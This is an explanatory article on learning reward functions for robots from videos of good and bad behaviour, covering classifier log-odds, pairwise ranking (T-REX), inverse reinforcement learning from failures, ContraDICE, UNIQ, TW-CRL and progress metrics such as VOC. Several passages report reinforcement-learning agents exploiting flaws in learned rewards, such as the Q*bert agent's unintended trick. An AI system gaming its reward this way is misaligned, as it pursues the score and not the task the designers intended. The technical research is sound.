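# Learning a reward function from videos of desired and undesired behaviour, and whether it transfers to new environments

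## What does it mean to learn a reward from videos of good and bad behaviour?

Reward learning from video trains a robot or simulated character without anyone having to define by hand what counts as doing well. People collect recordings of behaviour they want and behaviour they do not want, and a neural network learns to tell them apart. The network then scores new behaviour, and the agent learns to increase that score, which serves as its reward. Most of the research is in robotics, where using one score for many tasks would save a great deal of engineering. A separate and harder question is whether the score still distinguishes good behaviour from bad in a room, on a task or with a robot arm that the recordings did not include.

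### A cup, a shelf and a bowl

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf without knocking over the bowl that stands in front of it. Many times a second the cameras deliver an image, and a *policy*, the rule that picks an action from what the cameras show, sends a command to the joints. One complete attempt, from first image to last, is a *rollout*. A *reward function* attaches a number to each moment of the rollout. *Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods that improve a policy by trial and evaluation: the robot tries, the reward function scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, write the target as

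J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

the total reward that policy π collects on average. Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The best policy is the one with the largest J. If the bowl does not affect the rewards, it has no effect on training, whatever the person had in mind.

An engineer could write the reward function by hand. A first draft might subtract the distance between cup and shelf at each step, add ten points when the cup stands on the shelf, and subtract five when the bowl tips. The engineer would then have to decide whether a bowl that slides two centimetres is a violation, and how many seconds of delay to accept for keeping well clear of it. And because the penalty is smaller than the bonus, knocking over the bowl on the way to the shelf still scores higher than leaving the cup where it is.

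Real cases are similar. For a standard simulated walker, designers combined terms for survival and forward movement with a penalty for control effort, according to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, attributes the difficulty to having to encode several competing objectives in a single number. In its example, a human-designed reward gets a humanoid to a package, but the humanoid never completes the delivery. Designers usually respond by writing a stand-in reward, training an agent on it, watching what the agent does and editing out whatever incentive went wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this loop as slow and ad hoc.

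In simulation, language models can now do much of this work. *RDA* reports that reward code from two such systems achieves higher success rates than the human-designed versions. But the code needs variables such as the cup's position, which a simulator supplies. Outside instrumented settings, such variables are usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*). The effort also grows with every task added to a general-purpose policy (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*). Explicit criteria could also be written in temporal logic, which makes them easier to debug. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) considers this approach but argues that such specifications have so far been hard to scale to the open world.

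### What a video leaves out

A person can see from a recording whether the bowl fell, and in principle a network can too, without being given coordinates. But video is an incomplete record of how to do the task. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes several limitations. Human video contains no robot action commands, and images alone do not determine the forces and contact dynamics. A human hand also moves differently from a gripper, and a head-mounted camera has a different view from a camera on a robot.

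Videos also don't record what the person intended. *HumanCOIN* (2026), which presents a dataset on human intent, notes that what happens next differs from what the person was trying to do whenever an attempt fails or is abandoned. A clip in which a hand carries the cup halfway and sets it down might show a failed delivery, a change of mind, or a successful delivery to the counter. Sorting the videos into desired and undesired helps because it adds a person's judgement of the outcome, which the pixels lack, though that judgement is coarse, often a single bit for a whole clip.

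Missing force readings may matter less for judging behaviour than for acting. In response to the objection that poor observability is the real bottleneck for reward models, Tian and colleagues argue that people judge the same robot behaviour accurately without force or touch readings. That seems right for a toppled bowl, but it is less persuasive for a cup that the gripper squeezed hard enough to crack, or a bowl that the arm hid at the moment of contact, because a human viewer would be guessing as well.

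*Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trains simulated agents with a handful of desired and undesired clips, and uses video because it is inexpensive to collect and needs no action or reward labels. *Physical AI* (2026) nevertheless counts consent, annotation and curation among the costs. Existing video collections already cover a wide range of everyday activity, and show the order of actions and how objects change. Video also shows unwanted behaviour directly, so people can film something being knocked over instead of having to define "knocking over". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) makes the same point about demonstrations in general. It argues that hand-coding a reward for driving is infeasible, yet labelling a drive as a success or a failure is straightforward. It adds that a non-expert can often produce failures easily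 in a safe simulator, though recorded failures on real robots remain scarce.

### Learning the reward instead of copying the actions

The simplest form of imitation, *behavioural cloning*, trains a policy to output the action that the demonstrator took for each observation. This requires recorded actions. Engineers can try to reconstruct them from the visible hand motion, but Wang and colleagues warn that occlusion and tracking errors corrupt the result. Osa and colleagues remark that it is not clear how to apply cloning to a sequence of images alone; the learner has to infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and then find a way to achieve it. Reward learning follows this approach. The network scores what happened, and reinforcement learning then finds the actions for whichever robot arm is used.

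A cloned policy reproduces the behaviour in its data, so its builders discard videos of failures. Tian and colleagues think this practice is partly why public robot datasets contain so few failures. A reward model can instead use a failure, such as the toppled bowl, as evidence of which behaviour is undesired.

A reward may also carry over to new settings better than the demonstrated behaviour does. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell, who called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Osa and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot, which can choose footholds on new terrain if it has learned which ones are stable. The distribution of past footsteps is little help there. They are more guarded about manipulation tasks, such as the one with the cup, because it is often difficult to pick out the features of a scene that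 matter to the task, and the demonstrated trajectories may be the simpler description. The reward's advantage therefore depends on the network having learned the features that matter, and using the reward requires a long period of practice in which the policy can exploit any error in the score.

A learned reward is *implicit*. In the handwritten draft, one line of code subtracts five when the bowl tips, and anyone can read that line or change the five to fifty. A learned reward has no such line because it is a function R_θ, with network weights θ, that takes the images of a rollout, usually together with an instruction, and returns a number or a series of numbers. The weights determine whether the bowl matters and how much, and in practice you find out by running videos through the model and looking at the scores.

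The idea is much older than the networks. Kalman posed the problem of recovering an objective from behaviour in control theory in 1964, and Russell gave it its modern form in 1998 as *inverse reinforcement learning*. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines this as inferring a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng were motivated by driving, because it is hard to write down how a driver trades one aim against another. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features. Neural networks gradually replaced the hand-picked features. Shiarlis and colleagues presented what was, to their knowledge, the first inverse reinforcement learning method to learn from failures as well as successes, and by 2017 other groups were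 inferring rewards from visual features of video. Later methods used *vision-language models*, which are networks pretrained on images or video together with text. Early reward models based on them measured how well a camera image matched a sentence describing the task. Recent ones, such as ReWiND, RoboReward and Robometer, are trained further on robot data from many tasks. Liang and colleagues count 114 methods that build on such pretrained networks.

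### Why successes alone leave the reward open

Imagine a training set of a thousand flawless deliveries and nothing else, and compare two candidate rewards for a finished rollout:

- R₁ = 1 if the cup is on the shelf, and 0 otherwise;
- R₂ = R₁, minus 5 if the bowl has fallen.

The bowl stands upright in all thousand videos, so R₁ and R₂ both assign each video a reward of 1. A thousand more such videos would not help distinguish them. For a rollout that ends with the cup on the shelf and the bowl broken, R₁ assigns 1 and R₂ assigns −4, and the videos provide no evidence for preferring either function.

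This is a small case of a general result. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, use the term degeneracy for the fact that many reward functions make the observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is one of them, because it makes all policies equally good. Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, a point that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch repeat from Russell in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Researchers can force a single answer, for example by choosing the reward that most sharply separates the demonstrator's behaviour from the alternatives, as Ng and Russell suggest. But this is a tie-breaking rule that adds no information about the bowl, and it could just as well favour a reward that penalises approaching the shelf from the left, if no demonstrator happened to do so.

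Including the bowl in the instruction doesn't guarantee that a reward model will penalize hitting it, even if the model was pretrained on web data and has presumably processed many accidents. Tian and colleagues recorded a case very similar to the running example. The instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without colliding with a bowl, but the lid hit the bowl on the way. All three reward models they tested still gave high rewards. They conclude that the models overweight signs of progress that merely accompanied success in the training data. One video can't establish how often this happens. They add that wrongly approving a failure is an error about negative outcomes, so it is very hard to calibrate how often a model will do it from data that contain no negatives.

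A single clip of a toppled bowl, marked undesired, rules out R₁ but doesn't single out R₂, because the clip might be bad for another reason, such as the arm moving too fast. Shiarlis and colleagues observe that a failed demonstration is more ambiguous than a successful one, since the whole attempt may be wrong or only one feature of it. Their method therefore compares failures with successes feature by feature. Failures have little influence where they resemble successes and shift the reward where they differ. This method needs a list of features to start with, whereas a network trained on raw video has to find its own.

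### Three contrasts that go by one name

A *negative example* is anything that the reward model learns to score low. Papers tend to list the different kinds together, although the model learns different distinctions from them. *Dream2Reward* (2026), for example, puts labels, comparisons, failures and constructed negatives in one list when it summarises recent models.

| Contrast | High score | Low score | What the model can learn |
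|---|---|---|---|
| Good against bad execution of one task | Cup on shelf, bowl upright | Cup on shelf, bowl on its side | What counts as a violation |
| Right task against a different task | Shelf video with "put the cup on the shelf" | The same video with "put the cup in the sink" | Which outcome the instruction refers to |
| Later against earlier moments of one success | Last second of a delivery | First second of that delivery | How far along a delivery usually is |

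Swapping the instruction is popular because it only requires changing a line of text. Its limitation, according to Liang and colleagues, is that a real mistake about the destination changes one relation in the scene, not the instruction. A model that can tell a shelf from a sink may still give full reward for the wrong shelf.

The contrast in time also takes almost no extra work to obtain, because every successful video contains it. ReWiND, for instance, plays successful videos backwards and trains its model to score the reversed part lower. Many such methods assume, as Zhang and colleagues state explicitly, that later states are closer to completion. This is true within a successful demonstration, but not when the arm moves without effect or loses what it had achieved. A real drop also happens as time moves forwards, unlike one simulated by rewinding a video. If the bowl topples at second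 four and the cup arrives at second eight, a score that reflects only the passage of time keeps rising even as the bowl topples.

Many systems mix these contrasts. RoboReward combines changed instructions with clipped videos. *RoboJev* (2026) relies on a success or failure label for each attempt, but describes an earlier model that combines a contrastive loss with a temporal-ranking loss. Mixing is sensible, but it makes the phrase "trained with negatives" uninformative, because every negative may be an edited success, in which case the model has never been trained on a failed delivery. That gap matters because, according to Liang and colleagues, a verdict can reject only the failed endings that its negative examples cover.

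### Three ways the environment can change

*Transfer* means that a reward learned in one setting leads to good behaviour when an agent optimises it in another. A reward may transfer across one kind of change in setting but not another. Here, s is the physical state of the scene, o is the camera image of it, and a is the robot's action.

With a *changed appearance*, the same state produces a different image. The probability of o given s changes, but the physics doesn't. For example, the kitchen has different lighting, the bowl is blue, or the camera sits lower. What counts as a good delivery stays the same, and the risk is that the network misinterprets the image. Such images may be *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the training data. Zhang and colleagues report that rewards based on a goal image or a demonstration can be sensitive to viewpoint, object appearance and layout.

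A *change in dynamics or body* changes the probability of the next state given s and a, or the set of available actions. For example, the cup may be full, the shelf may be slippery, or a two-fingered gripper may replace the human hand in the videos. (The body that acts is usually called the *embodiment*.) Copied actions may fail here, while a reward that depends only on where the cup and bowl end up could still be correct. In practice, a new body nearly always changes the appearance too, because the arm is in the picture.

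A *changed correlation* is a change in which features occur together. It is harder to spot, because the image of each state and the laws of motion can both stay the same. If the arm draws back after releasing the cup in every desired video, and ends still extended in the undesired ones, then "arm drawn back" separates the two sets about as well as "cup on shelf" does. Drawing back is then a *spurious feature*, meaning one that accompanies good behaviour in the videos but is not what makes it good. The correlation breaks when an arm draws back while still gripping the cup. This can happen even in the room where the videos were shot, because a policy in training tries thousands of things that no demonstrator did. If drawing back early raises the score, reinforcement learning will make it more frequent.

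## How does the contrast between good and bad videos become a reward?

A network that can sort desired from undesired videos must still produce a score for each moment of a new rollout before it can be used as a reward. Several methods do this, and all of them raise the score for what is common in the good footage or lower it for what is common in the bad, so any of them could reward an arm for drawing back. The methods differ in what the score means and what data they need.

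### The odds from a binary classifier

The simplest method is to train a binary classifier. The Stanford lecture *Learning Rewards* describes collecting examples of successful and unsuccessful states, training a network to output 1 for the successes and 0 for the failures, and using its output as the reward. This also works for *transitions*, which are short steps from one image to the next and so show movement as well as position.

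Let p_good(x) be the share of the good footage that consists of transition x, and p_bad(x) its share of the bad footage. If training draws equally from both sets, the standard logistic loss leads the network towards the output D(x), between 0 and 1, that maximises

p_good(x) · log D(x) + p_bad(x) · log(1 − D(x)).

Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_good/D = p_bad/(1 − D), and so

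D(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_bad(x)).

The odds D/(1 − D) are then simply p_good/p_bad, and their logarithm, the *log-odds*, is

r(x) = log p_good(x) − log p_bad(x).

As a reward, this number says how many times more common a transition is in good footage than in bad, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the cup-and-shelf videos contain only a few coarse kinds of transition:

| Transition | Share of good footage | Share of bad footage | D | Reward (log-odds) |
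|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup comes down on the shelf, clear of the bowl | 30% | 10% | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Forearm brushes past the bowl | 2% | 20% | 0.09 | −2.30 |
| Gripper closes on the cup | 15% | 15% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gripper throws the cup | 0% | 0% | undefined | whatever the network extrapolates |

Closing the gripper gets no reward, even though every successful delivery requires it, because it is equally common in the good and bad videos. The agent has to learn through practice that grasping leads to rewarded transitions later. For the same reason, the harmless parts of a bad video get no penalty. Each label covers a whole video, so the calm approach before the bowl falls is labelled bad, but the same approach appears in the good videos and the two cancel out.

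The loss contains no term for the thrown cup, so the network's output depends on which training images it treats as similar, and that output can be high. Stanford's lecture warns that reinforcement learning seeks out states the classifier rates highly, and may find ones that were not in its training data. The log-odds are also unbounded. If a transition appears in 5% of the good footage and never in the bad, its ideal reward is infinite, and only the limits placed on the network's training keep the actual value finite. This is one reason to regularise the classifier, which the lecture also recommends.

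If D itself is the reward, an agent that can prolong an episode gains by doing so, because D is never negative. Log-odds can be negative, but they depend on the ratio of good to bad footage. With ten times as much good footage as bad, and no correction for it, every log-odds value rises by log 10 = 2.30, and brushing past the bowl now scores 0. This shift is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but otherwise it favours longer ones.

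The negative set can also include states that the agent visits during training. Stanford's lecture describes adding them so that the agent cannot exploit a state the classifier overrates for long. If the positives are all the states and actions of a demonstration, this becomes *generative adversarial imitation learning*. The classifier's output then has a different meaning, because it compares the demonstrations with whatever the agent currently does, good or bad. According to the lecture, balanced batches keep the output at 0.5 or more for successful states. By the formula above, this is true only of states that the agent visits no more often than they occur among the positive examples. If the agent repeatedly heads for one successful state, its reward there will fall.

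Other classifiers take two videos as input, like DVD, which judges whether both show the same task.

### Comparing one clip with another

A label on a clip doesn't tell the network which frames are to blame. Pairwise comparison gets round this by scoring the clip as a whole. The network gives a reward to each frame, and R(A) is the sum of those rewards over clip A. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952 and was designed for ranking things from paired comparisons, turns two such sums into the probability that A is the better clip:

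P(A better than B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)])).

If a person preferred A, the loss for that pair is −log P(A better than B). Suppose the rewards add up to 4 for A, a clean delivery, and 2.5 for B, which topples the bowl. The difference of 1.5 gives a probability of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70. Training pushes R(A) up and R(B) down in proportion to 1 − P, here 0.18, so pairs that the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further influence.

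The probability depends only on the difference between the sums, so totals of 104 and 102.5 would give the same result. A total of zero therefore has no special meaning, whereas a log-odds of zero marks a transition that is equally common in both sets. The comparison also doesn't show where in the clip the missing 1.5 points belong. They could be one large deduction when the bowl tips or a tiny deduction in every frame. The network narrows the possibilities because it has to give identical images identical scores. The opening seconds look alike in both clips, so over many pairs the difference has to come from frames that differ. Unfortunately, these include frames that differ for irrelevant reasons.

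Pairing each good clip with each bad one turns the labels into comparisons, so fifty of each yield 2,500 pairs. But those pairs never compare two good clips, so they lack the information a person adds by saying that one good delivery was smoother than another. People also find it easier to say which of two rollouts is better than to say how good one is, according to Stanford.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained Atari agents from pairwise preferences, but people had to keep supplying judgements during training. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which instead learns from a fixed set of recordings ranked from worst to best, all of which may be poor. T-REX doesn't use the demonstrator's actions, and it fits the reward without running the game.

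For most of the Atari games, the reward network was trained on 6,000 ranked pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long, cut from twelve recordings of an agent at different stages of its training. The score and the number of lives were masked in the images so that the network could not read them off. An agent then trained on the learned reward beat the best recording in seven of eight games. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best recording. An agent that only imitates has no reason to go beyond its examples, but a reward learned from rankings can capture whatever increases from the worst recording to the best, and that can keep increasing past the best one. Any ranked pair also rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, because such a reward would rate both snippets the same.

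The extrapolation did not always work. In the game Hero, the agent scored nothing, although one recording had 13,235 points. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games with no clear winner. In Q\*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, yet the agent reached 32,346 points, against 800 for the best recording. It did this by repeatedly making an enemy jump off the edge of the board, a trick that none of the recordings contained. A high final score is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is accurate.

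T-REX also relies on time more than its description suggests. When Brown and colleagues paired two Atari snippets, the one from the better recording never started earlier than the other. This improved results, probably in part because it encourages a reward that rises as the game goes on. So the network learns partly from quality and partly from the assumption that later is better. The rankings don't have to be very accurate, though. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX still worked when about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Rankings by crowd workers, which agreed with the true order for 63% to 88% of pairs, still produced agents that beat the recordings in five of the eight Atari games.

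Pairwise losses are still in use. Robometer, for example, combines preferences between whole rollouts with a progress estimate for each frame, as *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) describes. But the loss that is better for ranking need not be better for expected reward, so *Learning from Failures* (2026) proves its guarantees about the two separately. It studies policies trained directly on successes and failures, without a reward model.

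### Matching successes and moving away from failures

Methods based on classifiers or comparisons can learn a reward from the recordings alone. Inverse reinforcement learning also finds how an agent optimising the current reward would behave, and corrects the reward where that behaviour differs from the recordings.

The *maximum-entropy* version starts with a list of features, such as "cup on shelf" and "bowl on its side", and a reward that adds them up with weights w_k. Let μ_k be the average amount of feature k in a rollout. The method looks for a policy whose averages equal those of the successful demonstrations. Many policies may satisfy this, and it picks the most random of them, so as to assume as little as possible beyond the match. In each round it computes a policy for the current weights, and then adjusts every weight with step size η:

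w_k ← w_k − η · (μ_k[agent] − μ_k[successes]).

If the agent tips the bowl more often than the demonstrators did, the weight on tipping falls.

Shiarlis and colleagues keep this rule and add a second set of weights for the failures:

v_k = (μ_k[agent] − μ_k[failures]) / λ,

so that the reward becomes the sum of (w_k + v_k) times each feature. The constant λ determines how much the failures count, and a large λ makes them count for little. The rule pushes the agent away from the average failure, in whichever direction the agent already differs from it.

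In an invented example, all rollouts start from the same positions and λ is 0.5. The bowl tips in 80% of the failures, in none of the successes and in 30% of the agent's current attempts. Then v for tipping is (0.3 − 0.8)/0.5 = −1, a clear penalty. "Cup on shelf" is true of all the successes, 90% of the failures and 60% of the agent's attempts, so its v is (0.6 − 0.9)/0.5 = −0.6. For the moment, the failures count against putting the cup on the shelf, because the agent does so less often than the people who failed. The weight w still favours it and keeps growing until the agent matches the successes, and v turns positive once the agent passes 90%. With λ at 10, v would have been only −0.03. Shiarlis and colleagues start with a large λ and shrink it during training because performance can otherwise oscillate, but this schedule should also limit early pushes in the wrong direction.

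They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target in a grid without hitting a moving obstacle, a problem similar to the one with the bowl. The standard method, trained only on successes, learned a reward that was flat around the obstacle. When the data also included failures, the reward was correctly lower there. Failures from just five starting positions still helped even when the successes covered 2,000 starting positions.

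The evidence from a physical robot is more limited. The researchers recorded 47 drives in which an expert steered a telepresence robot towards one person while avoiding another, and for safety they produced 59 failures in a simulator. The true reward was unknown, so they fitted one reward to the successes and another to the failures, and treated these as the truth. By that standard, the new method came closer than the standard method to the good driving but was no better at avoiding the bad driving, apparently because imitating the good driving was already enough.

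Even this task required 1,401 features defined by hand and a model of how the robot's actions change its position. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. The update for successes then raises the score of states where the demonstrators spend more time than the agent, and lowers it where the agent spends more. But the method was tested on path-planning problems with discrete states, and it still needs a table of transition probabilities, which a folder of kitchen videos doesn't include.

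### Subtracting one divergence from another

A more recent method describes behaviour by how an agent divides its time. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that the agent spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let d_good and d_bad be the same quantity for the good and bad demonstrations. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*

KL(d, p) = Σ d · log(d/p)

is zero when d and p are equal, and large when the agent spends much of its time where p has little. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, choose the policy that minimises

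F(d) = KL(d, d_good) − α · KL(d, d_bad).

The agent should be close to the good demonstrations and far from the bad ones, and α sets the importance of the second aim. Writing out both sums and collecting the terms gives

F(d) = (1 − α) · Σ d · log d − Σ d · [log d_good − α · log d_bad].

The bracket contains no reference to the agent's own distribution. It gives a fixed number for each state and action, and the agent collects the average of that number over the time it spends there. In other words, it is a reward:

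r(s, a) = log d_good(s, a) − α · log d_bad(s, a).

The remaining term, (1 − α) Σ d log d, favours policies that spread their time out. It also determines the curvature of F, because the reward part is linear in d. The second derivative of d log d is 1/d, which is positive, so F is *convex* when α < 1, meaning that any minimum an algorithm finds is a global one. At α = 1 the term vanishes, leaving ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward log(d_good/d_bad), which is the log-odds of the binary classifier. When α > 1, F curves downwards, and an algorithm can get stuck at one of several extreme solutions.

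For α below 1, the reward, unlike the log-odds, favours transitions that are common in the good demonstrations even when the ratio of good to bad is the same. The transition that made up 30% of the good footage and 10% of the bad has the same ratio as a rarer one at 3% and 1%, so the classifier gives both 1.10. With α = 0.5, the common transition gets log 0.30 − 0.5 · log 0.10 = −0.05, and the rare one gets −1.20. An unusual but good way of doing the task therefore scores lower.

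Hoang and colleagues call their algorithm ContraDICE. It is *offline*, which means that it learns from stored data without any practice. Labelled demonstrations are scarce, so it also uses a large unlabelled collection, with distribution d_U. One classifier compares the good data with this collection and another compares the bad data with it. The reward is then the first classifier's log-odds minus α times the second's:

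Ψ = log(d_good/d_U) − α · log(d_bad/d_U).

In theory, this doesn't change the solution, because the leftover term becomes (1 − α) · KL(d, d_U). In practice, that term keeps the policy close to behaviour covered by the data, which partly protects against the thrown-cup problem.

Across 18 datasets for simulated walking, hand manipulation and kitchen tasks, ContraDICE averaged 94.1 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the reference expert 100. Without the bad demonstrations it averaged 78.8. The benefit varied between datasets. On one version of a task that involves moving an object with a robot hand, the score rose from 34.5 to 92.1, but on a door-opening dataset it rose only from 104.7 to 105.0. The researchers also adapted an older classifier-based method to good and bad data, and it averaged only 9.2, so the way a method uses failures matters a great deal. However, "bad" in these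 datasets mostly means unskilled, which is different from a competent delivery that breaks a rule. On the walking tasks, for example, the bad demonstrations came from random or half-trained policies.

### Learning only what to avoid

Three of the same researchers had earlier tried to do without good demonstrations altogether. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, look for a reward r and a policy π that together minimise

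E_undesired[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) + ψ(r),

where E_undesired[r] is the average reward of the undesired demonstrations, E_π[r] is that of the policy, H(π) measures the policy's randomness, and ψ stops the reward from growing without limit. The result is a reward that is low for the undesired behaviour and high for what the policy does instead. Solving this amounts to making the policy as different as possible from the undesired one. The number therefore measures unlikeness to the bad examples, and nothing in it refers to the task. When the researchers rewrite the problem in the form they use for training, it also loses the convexity that ContraDICE has.

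Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ on simulated robots that incur a cost for unsafe behaviour, and counted any rollout above a cost threshold as undesired. UNIQ had the lowest cost in every task of the Safety-Gym benchmark. In a button-pressing task, its cost was 12.2, compared with 61.5 for the next best method. But its return, which measures how well the robot did the task, was only 8.8, while the other methods achieved between 22 and 27. They explain that the robot could not get a high return while avoiding the undesired actions.

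Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, also build a reward from failures, by training a classifier to measure how much the agent's behaviour differs from those failures. Their agent practises in an environment that already gives an occasional reward for success, which guides it towards the goal.

ContraDICE and UNIQ both learn from states and actions, not raw video. The states in their experiments are lists of numbers from a simulator, such as joint angles. In ContraDICE's pseudocode, the two classifiers take only the state that follows each action as input, so a similar reward could in principle come from images, but the policy still learns from recorded actions.

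### Weighting each moment by when it happened

In a failed delivery, the last frame usually shows more of the failure than the first. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, build this into the training labels. They start from the idea of a *trap state*, from which no action can lead to the goal any more, like an object that has fallen off the table. They assume that every successful rollout ends in a goal state and every failed one in a trap. The probability that the rollout has already got there by step t, out of T steps, is then roughly

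w(t) = 1 − (1 − (e^{kt} − 1)/(e^{kT} − 1))^t,

where k controls how strongly the weight concentrates at the end. Each state in a success gets the label +w(t), each state in a failure gets −w(t), and a network learns to predict the labels by minimising the squared error.

In a delivery of eight one-second steps with k = 0.5, the weights at seconds 2, 4, 6 and 8 are 0.06, 0.40, 0.93 and 1. At second 2, the approach looks the same in good and bad videos, so the labels of +0.06 and −0.06 average to zero. At second 8, a frame with the cup on the shelf gets +1 if the bowl is upright and −1 if it isn't, so the network can reduce its error only by using the bowl's orientation. However, if the bowl topples at second 4, that frame gets only −0.40, a smaller penalty than the uneventful seconds that follow, because the label's sign depends on how the rollout ended and its weight grows with time.

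The network minimises squared error, so its ideal output for a state is the average of the labels that state received. Li and colleagues show that, with equal numbers of successes and failures, this average is proportional to the probability that the state is a goal minus the probability that it is a trap. Without the time weights, the labels would be +1 and −1, and the average would be 2D − 1, where D is the binary classifier's output. The transitions with log-odds of 1.10 and −2.30 would get 0.50 and −0.82. These values give the same information as the log-odds but on a bounded scale, which limits the damage a single extreme value can do.

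In two mazes with hidden traps, agents learned faster and reached a higher final return with the time weights than with constant labels. Using both successes and failures worked better than using either alone. The agents also found a shortcut that no demonstration had shown. This makes sense because early states on the demonstrated path receive almost no reward, so the agents have little reason to follow it closely. The method's assumptions limit its use. The researchers say that it suits tasks that progress towards an outcome, but not repetitive movement such as running, and that k needs tuning for every new task. If the arm topples the bowl, sets it upright again and finishes the job, a person might well mark the rollout as undesired, even though it contains no trap state.

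### What each construction needs

| Construction | What people have to provide | Recorded actions | Environment needed to fit the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier | Good and bad labels | No | No, unless the agent's own states serve as negatives |
| Pairwise comparison (T-REX) | A ranking, or a preference for each pair | No | No |
| Inverse reinforcement learning from failure | Good and bad demonstrations, and a list of features | Yes | Yes, or a model of its transitions |
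| Difference of divergences (ContraDICE) | A few good and bad demonstrations, and a large unlabelled set | Yes | No |
| Avoidance only (UNIQ) | Undesired demonstrations and a large unlabelled set | Yes | No |
| Time-weighted contrast (TW-CRL) | Successful demonstrations, and a way to tell success from failure | No | Yes, to collect the failures |

If only labelled video is available, the practical options are the classifier and pairwise comparison. Time-weighted labels would also work if the collection already contained failures, since they require only an outcome and the position of each frame. Li and colleagues, however, worked with simulator states and gathered their failures by letting the agent practise. The choice among these options depends largely on what the people watching the videos can reliably judge. A label can record whether an attempt broke the bowl, but if all the attempts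 succeed and some are merely clumsy, a ranking keeps information that a label would discard.

Training the policy requires actions even when the reward doesn't. These actions come from the agent's own practice or from stored data that includes them.

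## How is the quality of a learned reward measured?

All of these methods give any video a score, whether or not the score is right. Testing the scores by training a policy is slow, so researchers usually first run the reward model on recorded videos and compare its scores with a reference they trust more. The reference may be the time elapsed in the video, a ranking of attempts, a grade, or, in simulation, the true reward. The choice of reference matters because a model can rank near the top by one measure and near the bottom by another.

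### Does the score rise through a successful video?

A common check is *value-order correlation* (VOC). Researchers take a video of a successful attempt, record the model's score at each sampled frame, and correlate the scores with the frames' positions in time. VOC is 1 if the score rises steadily from start to finish and −1 if it falls steadily. The only label required is that the attempt succeeded.

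Some papers compute VOC, the correlation between a video's reward scores and time, with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. Others use Pearson's correlation, which also depends on their size. If the scores at five evenly spaced moments are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0, Spearman's correlation is 1 but Pearson's is 0.89, because of the jump at the end. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses Spearman's, while the survey by Liang and colleagues uses Pearson's. Both tested the 8B version of TOPReward, whose score is the probability that a vision-language model answers "true" when asked whether the task is complete. Its VOC was 0.82 in *RoboValue* and 0.38 in the survey, but the videos also differed, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the formula. *LEMUR* (2026) uses the name VOC for a correlation with the true reward instead of with time.

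A model can achieve a perfect VOC without looking at the images. Liang and colleagues included a control that outputs only the fraction of the video elapsed. Its VOC was 1.000, higher than any real model they tested, but it would also give a perfect score to a delivery that breaks the bowl. Computing VOC only on successes can't detect this flaw. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), for example, computes VOC on clean successes and leaves out failures and recoveries.

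Adding those videos would not fix the measure, because it rewards predictions that rise over time even when the robot's true progress falls. Suppose the robot drops the cup after second 4, picks it up again and finishes at second 8, so that true progress at each second is 10, 20, 40, 50, 30, 15, 60 and 100%. A model that reports these values gets a rank VOC of 0.69, while one whose predictions keep rising through the drop gets 1.

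Liu and colleagues therefore play each successful video forwards and then backwards. Their *Cycle-VOC* averages the score's rank correlation with rising progress in the forward half and its rank correlation with falling progress in the reversed half. A score that only tracks elapsed time gets +1 and −1, which average to 0. The 32B version of TOPReward had a VOC of 0.94 but a Cycle-VOC of only 0.25, so its score must have tended to rise even while the task was being undone. The general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol had a VOC of 0.99 and a Cycle-VOC of 0.96.

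A model that scores each image separately could do well on Cycle-VOC and still fail to measure progress through a long task. After putting away the first of three cups, for example, the robot may look much as it did at the start. *Memory-VOC* applies the ordinary VOC calculation to videos with such repeated states. Robometer scored 0.89 on Cycle-VOC but 0.02 on Memory-VOC. TOPReward-32B scored 0.91 on Memory-VOC, but a reward that simply rose with elapsed time would also score well, so the two tests are most useful together.

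### Ranking whole attempts

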